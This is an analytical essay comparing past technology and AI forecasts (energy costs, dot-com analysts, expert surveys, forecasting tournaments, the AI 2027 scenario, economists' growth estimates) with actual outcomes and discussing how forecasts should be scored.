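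*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether simple formulas would have predicted energy costs better than experts did. Some of the formulas used Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a $100 product costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Other formulas used a version of Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of production. The study covered six technologies for which experts had made estimates. It compared those estimates, and the forecasts the formulas would have given in various past years, with actual costs in 2019.

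The formulas' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the actual costs fell within the formulas' ranges of uncertainty more often. Experts also tended to give narrower ranges in forecasts for 2030, so they seem to have been more confident with less reason. But nearly all the forecasts were too pessimistic, including those from the formulas. Career interests and industry specialisation can't bias a formula, so some of the experts' error probably came from progress speeding up in a way that past data didn't show.

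The cost of wind power fell much faster after 2015 than experts had predicted that year. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that by 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier group had predicted. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most energy-economy models have also overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how much people would build. But forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

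### Driverless cars and dot-com shares

In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Neither happened, although Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Both forecasts came from companies with cars and shares to sell, so they are weak evidence of what independent experts believed.

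The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a better way to compare forecasts with what happened. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. He began scoring them in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), planning to do so every year and promising never to edit the originals. This makes it hard for him or his critics to remember only the predictions that suit them.

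Many securities analysts were far too optimistic about internet and telecommunications companies before the crash that began in 2000. The Nasdaq index, which included many of those companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. In April 2003 ten investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators. The regulators said the firms had let their investment bankers, who earned fees from the companies the analysts covered, influence what the analysts published. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges. Henry Blodget, known for his Amazon stock forecast, and Jack Grubman, a star telecommunications analyst, accepted lifetime bans from the industry. Regulators had accused Grubman of recommending companies he doubted in private.

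If an analyst published a "buy" rating without believing it, the rating was a sales pitch and should not count as a forecasting error. Counting the ratings of the late 1990s can't separate sales pitches from sincere forecasts, so they are poor evidence that experts honestly expect too much of new technology. There was probably plenty of sincere optimism too, since investors bought the shares at those prices with their own money.

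### What a list of successes leaves out

Suppose doubters reject 100 new technologies and 5 of them succeed. Someone who writes a book about those 5 will find that the doubters were wrong every time, although they were right about 95 of the 100. This is selection on the outcome, and it affects the examples of mobile phones and solar power as much as the example of Kodak's digital cameras.

Being right 95 times out of 100 doesn't prove the doubters had good judgement either. If only 5% of all new technologies succeed, anyone can get that score by rejecting everything. To find out whether the doubters could tell good technologies from bad ones, one also needs to know how the technologies they accepted turned out. In this invented example they accepted another 100:

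| | Successes among 100 rejected | Successes among 100 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters with good judgement | 5 | 30 |
| Doubters with no judgement | 5 | 5 |

The book about the 5 rejected successes would be the same in both cases.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that most of the arguments he had seen on the question were purely anecdotal. Believers list a few predictions that look prescient, and skeptics make the same mistake by listing a few that failed badly.

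### Scoring forecasts by the hundred

A better method is to score every checkable forecast in a set of old documents. One of the most famous is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts rate them for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, giving high marks to the widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

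The forecasts in *The Year 2000* did much worse than the futurists who made them seem to have expected. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave 25 "less likely" innovations odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (about 17% to 83%), so they must have thought each of the main 100 had a better than 83% chance. On this reading, they expected technology to advance much faster than it did. They also wrote that the book wasn't an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is odd given that it contains such a list.

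Other studies cover more documents and use stricter rules:

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Experts' average rating was "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 in all | 1–10 | Event came close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same set) | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | Same | 35% |
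| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | Technology ready by 2020 | Average score 0.76 out of 1 |

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, with an allowed error of 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a 1990 forecast that something would happen in 2000 was successful if it happened between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts based on numerical data did best on this test. Experts were worse at predicting when something would happen but relatively good at predicting whether it would, since the events they predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point.

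Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise with long-range forecasts about population, the economy and energy as well as technology. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion only 16%. The 16% is limited evidence about experts in general, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single report that the research organisation RAND published in 1964. Some of that report's forecasts are baffling, such as its prediction that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, even though the bazooka had appeared more than twenty years before the report. The 48% also depends on a few documents, including a NASA report that scored 68% and a United Nations report on agriculture that scored 20%.

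The two studies also disagree about whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found that it dropped steeply beyond ten years, while Mullins found about the same success rate for forecasts of 10 years (34%), 11 to 20 years (33%) and more than 20 years (36%). The scoring rule partly explains Mullins's result, because a 10-year forecast can be off by only three years and still count as correct, while a 30-year forecast can be off by nine. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found a steep drop, so the choice of documents must matter a great deal.

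Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports much better results for forecasts made in the 1990s about warfare in 2020, taken from sources that included a research report, a magazine article and a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in 2018, two years before the deadline, and gave partial credit where a prediction was half right. The score is probably high mainly because a technology counted as a success if it was ready at any time up to 2020, even if it had arrived fifteen years early. Under the rule that Fye and Mullins used, a 1995 forecast for 2020 would have failed if the technology had arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti's scores therefore mostly reflect errors of optimism, and not cases where a technology arrived earlier than forecast.

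The most consistent finding across the collections is that forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, against less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. Albright attributes the difference to computing already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. But it is much easier to predict that communication will become cheap than to predict how many people will buy a mobile phone.

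The studies by Fye and Mullins both found that events were as likely to arrive earlier than predicted as later, which counts against a general tendency among forecasters to predict events too early or too late. However, lateness can only be measured for events that have happened. Human hibernation hasn't, so the average excludes it, and the forecasters look less over-optimistic than they were. The studies also miss errors in the other direction, because none of them counts important technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious gap in their own work.

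The wording of old forecasts also makes them hard to score. Under Mullins's rules, a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as correct, because someone had built one, but a prediction that they would be commonplace does not. The driverless-car forecasts of the 2010s would do rather well by the first standard and badly by the second. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and that researchers seldom have a simple forecasting method to compare them with. Without one, a forecaster can get a high score by predicting easy things, such as that the world will still have more than 5 billion people in ten years.

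Who makes a forecast matters at least as much as the method they use. The software engineer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists and put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%.

### How often trends jump

If technology often leapt far ahead of its past trend, even careful forecasters would regularly predict advances too late. AI Impacts looked for such leaps by measuring 38 trends, after starting with about ninety suggestions from the public and its own staff (AI Impacts, 2019). It found only ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous rate. Grace (2020) mentions another five that clearly put a trend between ten and a hundred years ahead.

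Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of the century-long jumps. In a discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one of the investigators explained that the 32% applies only to the strongest candidates, which had already survived two rounds of selection. It is therefore not the chance that any given technology will jump.

Even in these hand-picked trends, big jumps were rare. AI Impacts calculates that about 1.4% of new data points were clearly a century or more ahead of trend, and these jumps made up about 14% of all progress. Some very important inventions caused no big jump. Penicillin cured syphilis, for example, but American deaths from the disease did not fall more than ten years ahead of trend.

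A forecaster who extended these trends would rarely have missed a jump of that size, but could still have been badly wrong afterwards, because some inventions changed the rate of progress. Before 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. A new material discovered that year was 140 years ahead of trend, and progress then sped up to about 5.7 degrees a year. A forecaster who noticed the jump but kept using the old rate would have expected a further rise of about 2 degrees over the next five years, while the new rate implied more than 28.

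## Surveys and tournaments on AI compared with what happened

The people who run surveys and tournaments on AI try to avoid the vagueness that makes old technology forecasts hard to score. They put the same question to many forecasters, collect probabilities, and decide beforehand how to judge the answer. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks and in mathematics, but one group came close, and some prominent forecasts had AI advancing faster than it did.

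### Four AI questions from 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

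Three of these asked about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

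| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecaster can give the actual outcome a low probability without making a mistake. Someone who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely bands gives only 10% to whichever band comes up. These forecasters did underestimate progress, since all three benchmark scores were well above what they expected and the gold medal came earlier. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they aren't independent tests.

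Forecasters in two earlier exercises also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Starting in 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both groups underestimated progress, with results on tests such as MATH falling in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark results there too. They had overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, so they weren't pessimistic about every aspect of AI.

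The 2022 forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

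The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in all of these cases. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. If the AI questions had been the only ones to resolve, the experts would have looked like the better forecasters, when they may just have been more optimistic about technology in general.

### Individuals, medians and simple rules

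Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants still failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

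Medians help when some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose three people forecast a benchmark score of 30%, 45% and 80%, and the result is 50%. The median misses by 5 points, while the average individual error is about 18. If the result is 90%, the median misses by 45 points and the average individual error is about 38. A median protects against one person's odd opinion, but not against a mistake that most people make, as happened on the AI questions.

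The success of the simple rules is weak evidence about AI in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who predicted no change would have done well on those questions but very badly on the MATH benchmark.

Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

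### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks new questions every month and repeats some old ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel's 339 experts include frequently cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

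One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts predicted a score of at least 90%. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI had passed the median expert's forecast more than three years early.

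AI reached another forecast level even sooner, on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel's median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, since the benchmark's problems change over time.

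This miss was smaller than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems in total. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. GPT-5.2 clearly beat that forecast, but the jump from one problem to five overstates how much AI in general had improved.

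The panel also underestimated how fast the time horizon would grow. In spring 2026, before the survey closed, METR's results nearly reached the experts' median end-of-year forecast of 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports almost the same median for superforecasters, 3.5 hours, and 3 hours for the public. The groups differed more about when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The experts apparently expected progress to slow sharply after 2026.

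Superforecasters also expected AI to overtake them sooner than experts or the public did. In the panel's forecasts for ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, they put the date at 2028 or earlier. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the experts' median as 2030 and the public's as 2033. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that the best AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. The company manages the superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, but its objection is reasonable, since people forecasting in 2024 and machines forecasting in 2026 faced different questions, and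 the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically.

### The respondents who were close

A less eminent group did better on the same kind of question. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, and asked them around the start of 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
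|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

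The forecasts were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a little too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. Epoch AI originally called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, when the best known score was 66.3%, but that score has since been corrected to 72.6%, which makes the miss nearly 13 points. The RE-Bench result may also be too low, because it comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher.

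The table doesn't show that many respondents had an advantage. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to about 72%. According to the AI Futures Project, which helped create the follow-up survey, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement. Most of the group therefore had to predict a rise on FrontierMath from 24% to 40%, rather than from 2% to 40%.

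The expert panel had all the information the AI Digest respondents had, and more, but expected much less progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and says this was higher than most. The median AI Digest respondent had predicted 40% by the end of 2025. The AI Digest respondents mostly followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to match people at everything by 2030. That half scored no better than those who expected such machines later, so the belief doesn't seem to explain the group's success.

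The same group's forecasts about dangerous capabilities were mixed. OpenAI at the time rated its models' potential for harm in several areas as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that these ratings would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise to medium and a 65% chance for autonomy, and both rose. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Many had thought models would be unable to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

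### Famous unsolved problems

The largest miss, measured in years, concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem was about 2054. Both he and the survey give the example of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. People had solved only one of the seven by the start of 2026.

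AI then helped solve two more within a few months. The first, by Todd's count, was a September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists results that year on two versions of the problem, with and without an outside force acting on the fluid. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that Alpöge published a formal proof of 17 million lines the same day.

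The survey's wording makes the miss slightly worse. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked when it would be feasible for AI to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, not that anyone had done it, so the condition may have held some time before September 2026. The quoted wording leaves open how much human help was acceptable, so someone could insist that the AI work alone.

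About 250 people answered each question in the 2023 round, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. That was the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks, ten years later than for installing the electrical wiring in a new home. The 2024 estimate was, if anything, a few years later, but slight differences in how the two figures were calculated could explain that.

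Singling out the mathematics question after the fact is selection on the outcome. With 39 tasks, a few will probably arrive far from the expected date even if the researchers are good forecasters overall. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked all 32 milestones from the first survey in the series, which 352 researchers answered in 2016, and judged the forecasts "just right" on the whole. That counts in the researchers' favour, but an error of nearly three decades on a question about one of the hardest things people do is still striking.

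In 2025 the median expert on the monthly panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The question allowed human help and a fifteen-year wait, and the 2026 proofs easily meet its conditions. The median expert correctly thought this outcome more likely than not, but the deadline was too distant for the forecast to show whether the experts considered 2026 plausible. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

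Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median of December 2035 and about a 26% chance of a solution before 2030. A solution counts only if an AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the Riemann proof probably wouldn't count even after publication. Two forecasters with the same view of AI could have given dates years apart on these questions.

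### When the wording changes the answer

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2047, but their forecast for the automation of every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two should happen at about the same time. The survey's organisers say they don't know what caused the gap. Respondents to the occupations question had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

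The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought an event had a given chance of happening. The others gave the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. For machines outdoing people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34. This difference doesn't account for the error in the mathematics forecast, because halving the 2024 estimate of about 30 years would still have put the first solution around 2039.

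A dispute about the monthly panel concerned a similar issue. In its first survey, the panel read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outdo any software engineer, and a 28% chance of the slow one. Murphy and colleagues worded the result the same way.

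But the question asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how probable each scenario was. A critic who replied to the announcement argued that it had misdescribed the result. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance of progress so obvious that 90% of the panel will call it rapid, and a 40% chance of much slower progress that only 10% will call rapid. The expert's probability of rapid progress is 60%, but the most likely share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 90%, and the average share is 58%. The expert could honestly have answered 90% or 58%. Some experts probably gave their probability instead because they thought the question asked for it.

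The critic also objected to the scenario descriptions. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and panelists had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. In December 2025 the institute revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

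Critics were right about the description, but the change doesn't affect the panel's other forecasts. A FrontierMath score or a time horizon doesn't depend on what the panelists will think in 2030, so several of those forecasts could be shown to be wrong without any argument over what they meant.

### Revenue and everyday use

The AI Digest respondents' forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure, partly because the survey's starting point of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent had applied the same growth to that total, the forecast would have been almost $22 billion. The old starting point therefore explains about 40% of the gap, and revenue growing faster than respondents expected explains the rest.

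Superforecasters on the monthly panel also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

A second miss on everyday use is harder to interpret. Most panelists expected AI to help with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey had shown panelists an old estimate of 2% for November 2024. A newer version of the same research suggests 4.1%, the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Panelists who saw 2% and answered 4% were predicting that use would double, while a rise from 4.1% to 5.7% is only about 40%. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the panelists'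 number was too low even though they expected AI use to grow faster than it did.

People who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its effects. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

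The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, two of its creators reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of predicted progress takes a little over 18 months. By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%, at which the same progress takes 16 months.

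The headline number depends on the averaging method, and Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. Taking every prediction separately gives an average pace of 75% even on the February data, or a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse guide. One component of the headline number is their own estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and that component fell behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025.

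Their misses went in both directions:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- It had OpenAI earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the company was earning about $20 billion.
- It put the first $500 billion valuation of an AI company in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
- The 80% time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast they had meant to publish, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they did publish, which contained an error.

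The revenue gap widened in 2026. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. Some of the project's staff also did well in the AI Digest survey. Among those who chose to be named, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th. Their worst results came from overestimating progress on software and machine-learning benchmarks. The rankings of staff who stayed anonymous are missing, which probably makes the team's results look better than they were.

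The heads of AI companies were often early too. Murphy and colleagues say that prominent company heads predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejected. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. The AI Forecast Ledger, an unsigned website, marks three such forecasts as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026): Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the predictions that drew the most attention, so its tally doesn't measure how often company heads are right.

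Its verdict on Altman also shows how much the grade of a vague forecast depends on the judge. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI systems would function more like employees. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate because people were by then using coding agents that worked increasingly on their own.

Company heads didn't always predict advances too early, either. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

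### A tally by one of the forecasters

Todd's October 2026 article compares most of these groups over the previous 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company heads were the main group to overestimate it. He suggests that a forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

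He calls this only a little too optimistic. The error is small in months, but a forecast of six months that takes 18 is off by a factor of three. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% when they judged older technology forecasts, and under that rule this one would have needed to come true within about eight months.

Todd is also scoring himself, having argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. He now thinks the article was too cautious. Of the five formal forecasts he reviews, three were inside the range he gave and two were much too slow. His comparison is useful because he gives numbers and admits bad misses, including the one on mathematics. But he chose which forecasts to compare, he didn't apply a single scoring rule to all the groups, and much of his evidence comes from the same monthly panel, so it doesn't independently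 confirm the panel's errors.

The ranking may already be out of date. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than experts did. They also expected artificial general intelligence in 2047, compared with 2050 for experts, assuming it arrives this century. The question defined this as an AI system that beats 90% of professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

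### How far they have changed their minds

The panel has revised its views modestly. In its first and eighth surveys, it forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a scale from the commentator Nate Silver, which rates credit cards 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity 8 (of the century) and agriculture 9 (of the millennium). Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's forecasts hardly changed. About three-quarters of the panelists stayed within one point of their earlier answer, even though AI had by then exceeded several of their benchmark forecasts.

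The *AI 2027* team changed their minds much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The team defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than keep the best humans and have no AI. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the whole team now thought it likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

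The main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a factor that high by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

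If METR is right, the forecasters who overestimated the pace of progress on most measures in 2025 underestimated it on this one in 2026. But METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the bottom of that range, the same 80% share would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

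## Economists and financial analysts on AI

Economists and financial analysts have to forecast both how fast AI's abilities will improve and what those abilities will be worth. Analysts who follow AI companies do the same job as those who followed Kodak. Economists face a similar problem on a larger scale, since they must judge how much a new technology will change an economy that mostly runs on old ones.

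### Forecasts of growth and employment

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took about eight hours on average, but only about 3% of the invited experts finished. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous names. Reweighting the answers for experience and continent had little effect.

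Everyone considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI outdoes people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. The economists gave this a 14% chance on average, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. These are their median forecasts for the United States:

| | Level in 2025 | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
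|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.4% (five-year average) | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Rapid progress would leave the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than the overall forecast implies, but growth of 3.5% would still be slower than the 4.1% the country averaged from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts expected faster growth, with a median forecast of 5.3% for the late 2040s.

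Economists who became much more optimistic about AI's abilities wouldn't need to change their growth forecasts much. Treating the medians as averages, a 14% chance of rapid progress with 3.3% growth and an overall forecast of 2.5% imply growth of about 2.4% in the other two scenarios. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would lift the overall forecast only to about 2.8%. So if these economists are badly wrong about growth, the error is more likely to be in the 3.3% estimate. They were unsure of that estimate, and the median economist's range for it was 1.2% to 5.5%.

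The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The comparison with electricity seems reasonable for AI that only assists people. It is weaker for the rapid scenario, because people had to redesign factories to use electric motors, whereas AI that could do most cognitive work might do much of the work needed to adopt it.

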